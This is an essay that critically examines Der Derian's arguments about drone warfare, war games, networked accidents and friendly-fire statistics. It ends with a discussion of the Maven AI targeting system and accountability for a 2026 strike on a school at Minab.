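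Evidence on psychological injury also makes it hard to believe that operators are simply numb. Williams cites a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber of diagnoses and counselling among American Air Force pilots, which found that drone operators have mental health problems at about the same rate as conventional combat pilots. The study leaves out the camera operators and analysts who watch the same video, and diagnoses can't separate distress about killing from the strain of the job. Gregory, in *Drone geographies*, describes crews who work shifts of ten to twelve hours and then drive home to their families. One camera operator said that over his first months the work felt more and more like real life, and yet "you become emotionally distant". Der Derian may be right about people like him. But distress doesn't make operators accountable, since they can suffer badly without ever having to explain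 a strike to anyone.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends the use of drones. He argues, as Williams summarises him, that armed forces on a justified operation have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft where this spares their own people risk, provided the aircraft do not make it harder to tell fighters from civilians or to keep the harm in proportion. A commander who sends a pilot where a drone would do just as well endangers the pilot needlessly. A crew in no danger is also freer to wait and look again.

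Strawser's argument answers the claim that the operator feels less. If remote crews choose targets as carefully as other crews would, it hardly matters whether they are brave or upset. The Uruzgan strike doesn't refute him, because it failed his own condition, but it shows that a crew that is itself safe may still rush if it thinks other soldiers are in danger. His argument does not answer the claims about the public and officials, because the duty applies only to justified operations, and someone has to be able to check whether an operation is justified.

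### What the public sees

Der Derian returned to drones in a 2017 essay for the Berggruen Institute, *The Cyber Age Demands a New Understanding of War*, writing that they pursue "a cleaner kill" despite the "virtual terror induced upon whole populations". He gives no evidence for the terror, though some exists. Gregory quotes David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, both close to the new American counterinsurgency doctrine, who warned in 2009 that frightened Pakistanis found militants less ominous than "a faceless enemy that wages war from afar". Gregory also quotes a British colonel who said much the same in 1923 about bombing Pashtun villages, when pilots still had to fly over them. Drones can stay overhead for much longer, which may well make the fear worse, but neither warning measures this effect.

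In the same essay, Der Derian says that President Obama ordered ten times as many drone attacks as Bush. This is about right. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama’s covert drone war in numbers* (2017) counts 563 strikes under Obama and 57 under Bush in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, though it describes them only as "largely by drones".

He then says that President Trump, barely two months into office, had increased the attacks by another 432 percent. The figure seems to come from Zenko's *The (Not-So) Peaceful Transition of Power*, which reports one strike every 5.4 days under Obama and one every 1.25 days under Trump. That makes the rate under Trump 4.32 times as high, which is a rise of 332 percent. World Beyond War, an antiwar group, printed the same error.

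The rate also depended heavily on two days in March, when strikes in Yemen made up about thirty of Zenko's 36 operations in 45 days. Another of the 36 was a raid by Navy SEALs. Without those strikes, the rate would have been about one operation every 7.5 days, slower than under Obama. Der Derian was still right that strikes became more frequent. Airwars' *Trump's first year in numbers* (2018) reports at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia over the full year, about three times the 52 that the Bureau recorded there in 2016.

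Outsiders did much of this counting, and their figures differed widely from the government's. In 2016 the White House estimated that drone strikes outside the main war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians from 2009 to 2015, while the Bureau counted between 380 and 801. Insiders said the White House published its estimate in response to pressure from the Bureau and similar groups. The Washington Times (2018) reported that analysts thought the Trump administration was reversing even this limited openness.

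All this supports Der Derian's claim that the public sees less, and it fits the military's earlier reluctance to count enemy dead. But officials are responsible for the secrecy, not the aircraft. Drones produce an enormous amount of video, but the military chose not to release the Uruzgan video. Much of what outsiders know about Uruzgan comes from a transcript of the crew's words.

Transparency might not draw attention to the dead either. In *Drone geographies*, Gregory draws on the writer Madiha Tahir's argument that American debates about the legal basis for strikes focus attention on Washington and away from the people in Pakistan who live under the drones. She says those people want the killing to stop and are not asking for transparency.

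### Who answers for the dead

Some of the people involved in the Uruzgan strike did face consequences. Major General Timothy McHale's inquiry concluded that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. The inquiry also blamed officers, as the Los Angeles Times headline *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) shows, and commanders reprimanded several of them.

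The blame was still hard to place, because so many people had a part in the strike. Gregory writes that a single drone patrol needed 185 people, not counting the staff at the air operations centre in Qatar. In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) found from the Uruzgan records that people treated compliance with the rules as a routine task to complete. The investigators mostly saw nothing odd in this. Holder warns that one incident can't show how common the habit is, but it suggests how responsibility could become diffuse without anyone hiding anything. If each person has done the required step, each can believe that the decision was in order.

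The closest match to Der Derian's warning is the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. American forces had watched Ahmadi for eight hours. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in September but punished nobody. A critic quoted by Common Dreams (2021) summarized its inspector's findings as error, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. But the inspector found "no violation of law", according to Consortium News.

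To show that drones caused this leniency, Der Derian would need to compare it with the response to similar mistakes by crewed aircraft. After a crewed American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined sixteen people, though none faced criminal charges. That comparison favours him, but two cases are far too few to prove the point, and the military did issue reprimands over Uruzgan, where a drone crew supplied much of the bad information.

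Live video can even put senior officials closer to the killing than they used to be. In September 2025, American commanders watched on a drone feed as a boat burned off Trinidad after a missile strike. After survivors appeared, Admiral Bradley, the commander in charge, ordered another attack, which sank the boat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had gone to his next meeting by then and learned of the decision a couple of hours later, according to Defense One (2025). He called it the right decision but said it was Bradley's. DeLong, who watched a similar feed in 2002, said he had made the decision himself.

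## How simulations, networks and machines come to steer decisions

DeLong and Hegseth could each name the person who gave the order to kill, but Der Derian also worries about cases where a simulation or a network has narrowed the choice in advance, so that nobody clearly makes the decision.

### War games and the Iraq plan

War games are much older than computers. The Prussian army used *Kriegsspiel* ("war play") before it beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and American officers set up a modern version at the Naval War College in Rhode Island in 1889. In *War as Game*, Der Derian says the Americans' games helped them anticipate nearly everything in the Pacific war against Japan except the kamikaze attacks. In 1958 the college installed a gaming computer that cost over $10 million and filled a three-storey building. By 2003 a single desktop computer there could do more. Der Derian thinks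 this progress has a drawback, because better simulations are easier to confuse with war.

Der Derian argues, roughly, that planners build a game out of what they already believe about an enemy. Officers who play it come to expect that enemy and write a war plan to match. They rehearse the plan in the next exercise, and if it goes well everyone trusts the plan more, although they have only tested it against their own assumptions. He calls this a "feedforward loop of the already known". In engineering, feedback corrects a machine by measuring what it has just done, as a thermostat does, while feedforward acts on a prediction without waiting for the result. Der Derian uses both words loosely, but feedforward fits his worry better, since his planners can't test their predictions against the real enemy until the war starts.

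Der Derian's first example is Internal Look, an exercise that Central Command, the headquarters for American wars in the Middle East, ran from Tampa in July 1990. General Schwarzkopf ran it partly in response to learning, two years earlier, that Iraq was using an American company's software to simulate an invasion of Kuwait. He had few other ways to prepare because, as Lynch recounts from the book, he then commanded "a paper army" with no troops or tanks of its own and spent most of his time on simulations.

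Der Derian writes that Iraq invaded while the exercise was still running, and that Central Command often confused messages about the real invasion with messages from the game. Schwarzkopf's memoir, *It Doesn't Take a Hero* (1992), gives a milder version, in which bulletins about real Iraqi troop movements looked so much like the game's that the message centre had to stamp the fictional ones "Exercise Only". So the staff noticed the problem and dealt with it. Internal Look is also an odd example of players being misled by a game, because its scenario correctly made Iraq the enemy and probably left Central Command better prepared to defend Saudi Arabia.

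The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports Der Derian's argument better. Central Command ran its Internal Look war game again in Qatar in December 2002, this time with reporters invited, which Der Derian regards as part of the pressure on Saddam Hussein. Eight days into the war, General William Wallace, who commanded the army's V Corps, said the enemy was "a bit different from the one we war-gamed against". His remark is good evidence that the games had shaped what officers expected. But Wallace was also saying publicly that the game differed from the battlefield, and the loop Der Derian describes is supposed to prevent that kind of correction.

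Millennium Challenge, a huge American exercise in the summer of 2002, shows the loop more clearly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who played the enemy, sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, which left little chance that the exercise would produce findings they did not want.

Der Derian cites a press conference as evidence that the Iraq war plan had no clear author. When the advance slowed and retired generals criticised the plan, a reporter asked Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld whether he was distancing himself from it. Rumsfeld called the plan superb. He said many people had discussed it over five or six months, while he mostly asked questions, and added, "I'm the boss, but I'm not the person who designs war plans." Der Derian concludes that the plan "seems to take on a life of its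 own", and then describes a war "with no rational origin but the game itself".

Rumsfeld's denial that he designed the plan proves little, because he was under attack and had reason to distance himself from it. He had asked General Franks to rework the Iraq plan in November 2001, more than a year before the exercise in Qatar, and Der Derian himself writes that the light ground force reflected Rumsfeld's wish to transform how America fights. Several people therefore shaped the plan, which is enough to explain why responsibility for it may have blurred. To blame the games, Der Derian would need to find an assumption that entered the plan through a game and would not have survived without the game's support. He doesn't identify one, and the games also don't explain why Washington wanted the war.

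### When every part works

On the last page of his 2000 essay, Der Derian asks whether virtuous war could produce "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the cooling water the reactor needed. Der Derian lists that accident with Chernobyl and, less convincingly, Mogadishu. He then asks about "a system-wide, networked accident" but does not answer the question.

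Der Derian returned to the subject in the 2009 edition of *Virtuous War*, in a chapter his publisher lists as "A Virtual Theory for the Global Accident". The chapter starts with Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, then turns to the military accidents that troubled the new Bush administration in 2001. He argues that such incidents now become "global events" because many players, complex systems and networked technologies interact fast enough to turn them into an international security crisis.

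Der Derian's theory is mostly about how events spread through networks, but a critic of automated war also needs to explain why accidents happen. In February 2001 an American submarine surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. In April an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and China held the spy plane's crew of 24 for eleven days. Neither collision needed a computer network, though networks carried the news around the world within hours. In a passage quoted by The Disorder of Things, Der Derian says he wants to know "why an event goes – or fails to go – critical and global", whereas Perrow wanted to know why the accident happened at all.

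A blackout is a better example of what Perrow meant. *Information Flows in War and Peace* briefly mentions a summer of power failures among the risks of dense networks. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault disabled the alarms in a control room. Each line that failed pushed more current onto neighbouring lines, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

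### The bomb at Shawali Kowt

Der Derian's best military example is an American bomb that hit an American position at Shawali Kowt, north of Kandahar, on 5 December 2001. Special forces there were calling in air strikes on the Taliban across a river and escorting Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader the same day. Lieutenant Colonel David Fox, a battalion commander, said in Frontline's *friendly fire* that two laser-guided bombs fell a little short of a cave entrance. The air controllers then turned to a B-52 carrying a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb, which steers itself to whatever coordinates it receives. The bomb landed about two kilometres short, on Fox's own position.

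The usual explanation is a battery change. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, an Air Force controller changed the batteries in his satellite positioning unit and did not re-enter the target. The unit automatically displays its own location after a battery change, and he radioed those coordinates to the bomber. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002), summarising a Washington Post report, gives much the same account.

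The explanation is probably right, but both newspapers relied on unnamed officials while the inquiry was still open. Franks told Frontline only that the ground team might have sent the wrong location or the aircrew might have released the bomb on the wrong coordinates. The Christian Science Monitor's *In era of high-tech warfare, 'friendly fire' risk grows* gives the battery explanation for a different bombing, at a prison compound near Mazar-e Sharif. This looks like a mix-up between the two incidents.

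If the battery account is true, this was a networked accident on a small scale. It is useful for a positioning unit to show its owner's location after a restart. The radio transmitted the coordinates correctly, the bomber released its weapon as asked, and the bomb flew to the location it was given. Greater accuracy made the mistake worse, because a less accurate bomb might have missed. But the fault was easy to fix, for instance with a warning on the screen or a rule that the aircrew must ask for the controller's own position and compare it with the target's.

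In the same essay, Der Derian complains about uncounted enemies, but he leaves out most of the friendly dead in his own example. He reports three special forces soldiers killed and nineteen soldiers wounded, and does not mention the Afghans who were fighting beside them. The Pentagon first reported six Afghan dead, the Los Angeles Times found about 25, and Jason Amerine, the American captain who fought with them, put the number at about 27.

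His other case, the American F-16 that bombed Canadian troops in 2002 and killed four, suggests a cause other than networks. A controller had told the pilot to hold fire, but the pilot believed he was under attack and dropped the bomb.

### What a rising share can show

In *War as Game*, Der Derian uses these accidents to argue more broadly that friendly-fire deaths have risen relative to deaths from enemy fire, and that this fault is built into virtuous war.

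*Who Goes There*, a study by Congress's technology office, counts 35 friendly-fire deaths among 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent. Stars and Stripes (2003) attributes the high share largely to the low number of American casualties. Friendly fire's share of deaths can rise without any more accidents. Suppose that in a hypothetical war friendly fire kills 10 soldiers and the enemy kills 90, so friendly fire accounts for 10 percent of the deaths. If better weapons and armour cut the enemy's toll to 15, the same 10 friendly-fire deaths make up 40 percent of the total.

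Der Derian also counts friendly fire and ordinary accidents together, saying they killed over half of the 270 Americans who died in the Gulf War. Friendly fire killed 35, so more than 100 others must have died in accidents such as crashes. His figure of 30 to 40 percent for Iraq in 2003 combines the two too.

The trend then reversed. CBS News' *Friendly Fire Deaths At All-Time Low* reports Army data showing that friendly fire killed 17 of the 1,575 soldiers who died over four years in Iraq and Afghanistan, about 1 percent. The Army credited training and equipment. Salon's *Is the Army lying about friendly fire deaths?* (2009) reports a figure of 24 among 3,059 Army deaths in Iraq, or 0.78 percent, and cites experts who thought it too low to believe. They had some reason for suspicion, since the Army had at first told the public that enemy fire killed Pat Tillman, a former football star shot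 by his own side in 2004.

Even if the later figures are right, they don't prove that networks reduced friendly fire. Roadside bombs killed many Americans in Iraq, which lowered the friendly-fire share, just as low enemy fire had raised it in 1991. Rasmussen (2007), an American naval officer, concluded in a staff-college thesis that the armed forces had not become less likely to hit friends and non-combatants by mistake since the Gulf War. A fair test would count such mistakes per strike or per battle, and compare units with and without the new equipment.

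A better argument for Der Derian's claim than the ratio is that people using weapons that reach beyond sight have to identify targets from a screen or a set of numbers. The Christian Science Monitor adds that soldiers who trust satellite guidance may call in bombs closer to themselves. But after the Gulf War, the Marine general Martin Brandtner argued in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* that a slower advance would have meant significantly more casualties from enemy fire. If he was right, the faster advance led to some friendly-fire deaths but fewer deaths overall.

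### Robots, Skynet and quantum AI

Der Derian says very little about machines that make decisions themselves. In 2003 he described an "increasingly robotic battlespace", but his examples were an invasion plan with fewer divisions and a Predator drone that people flew. He added that land war would still need soldiers on the ground. At one of the army's exercises, he asked an escort officer how close the world was to *The Terminator*, in which a computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Lynch, who retells the story, presents it as Der Derian pushing his luck.

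Der Derian later turned to quantum physics. He published an essay on quantum war in 2013, then set up Project Q in Sydney to discuss quantum technology before armies put it to use. In his 2016 interview with E-International Relations, he worried mainly about computers that could break today's encryption. He compared the moment to 1939, when Einstein and Leo Szilard warned the American president about nuclear fission and nobody had yet thought through the consequences of a bomb. He said only one sentence about AI, that people must "start to get our heads around the idea of quantum artificial intelligence", and did not explain what it would do in a war.

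This is far too little to count as a theory of autonomous weapons. Gobeil, not Der Derian, extended the argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and Ernst extended it to autonomous networks.

The feedforward loop is the part of Der Derian's work that applies best to AI. A program might rank targets and learn from the ones officers approved in the past. If officers approve most of what it ranks highly, an old mistake can come to look like a confirmed fact. This can happen even when people still make the decisions, if they stop looking for evidence from outside the system.

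### Maven and the school at Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made this worry concrete. Maven, an AI targeting system supplied by the American company Palantir, helps people find, rank and assign targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame that strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

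Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and its databases did not show where the embassy was. Der Derian's 2000 essay quotes an unnamed NATO official as saying of that strike, "We hit what we were aiming for". If the records for Minab were simply old, the strike there was the same kind of failure, and the first people to question are those who should have updated them.

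Over-reliance on AI is a different failure, in which someone could have rejected the target but trusted the software's recommendation instead. The reports of ignored warnings make this plausible, though people ignore warnings without software too. The pace of the campaign, 1,000 targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, suggests haste. But fifty officers sharing the work around the clock could spend over an hour on each target, and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. Investigators would need to know how long someone looked at this target and what the screen showed.

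None of these accounts describes a machine choosing and attacking the school on its own. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He was therefore describing how the system is meant to work, and his assurance doesn't establish whether anyone checked this target carefully.

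Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true even if the software contributed to the deaths, because a program can pass on an old record while working as designed. The positioning unit at Shawali Kowt was similarly working as designed when it displayed the wrong location.

Defenders of such systems have a good reply to Der Derian's worry about responsibility. Software can record which data it displayed, what it recommended, who approved the target and how long they took. A controller reading numbers over a radio leaves much less of a record. With a full log, investigators could distinguish outdated data from careless approval, and might trace responsibility more easily than after an older kind of air strike.

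But a log is only useful to people who can read it, and it may show which officer pressed the button but not which commander set the pace. Amodei's uncertainty suggests that a company can supply the model without knowing how the military used it. The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the war began.
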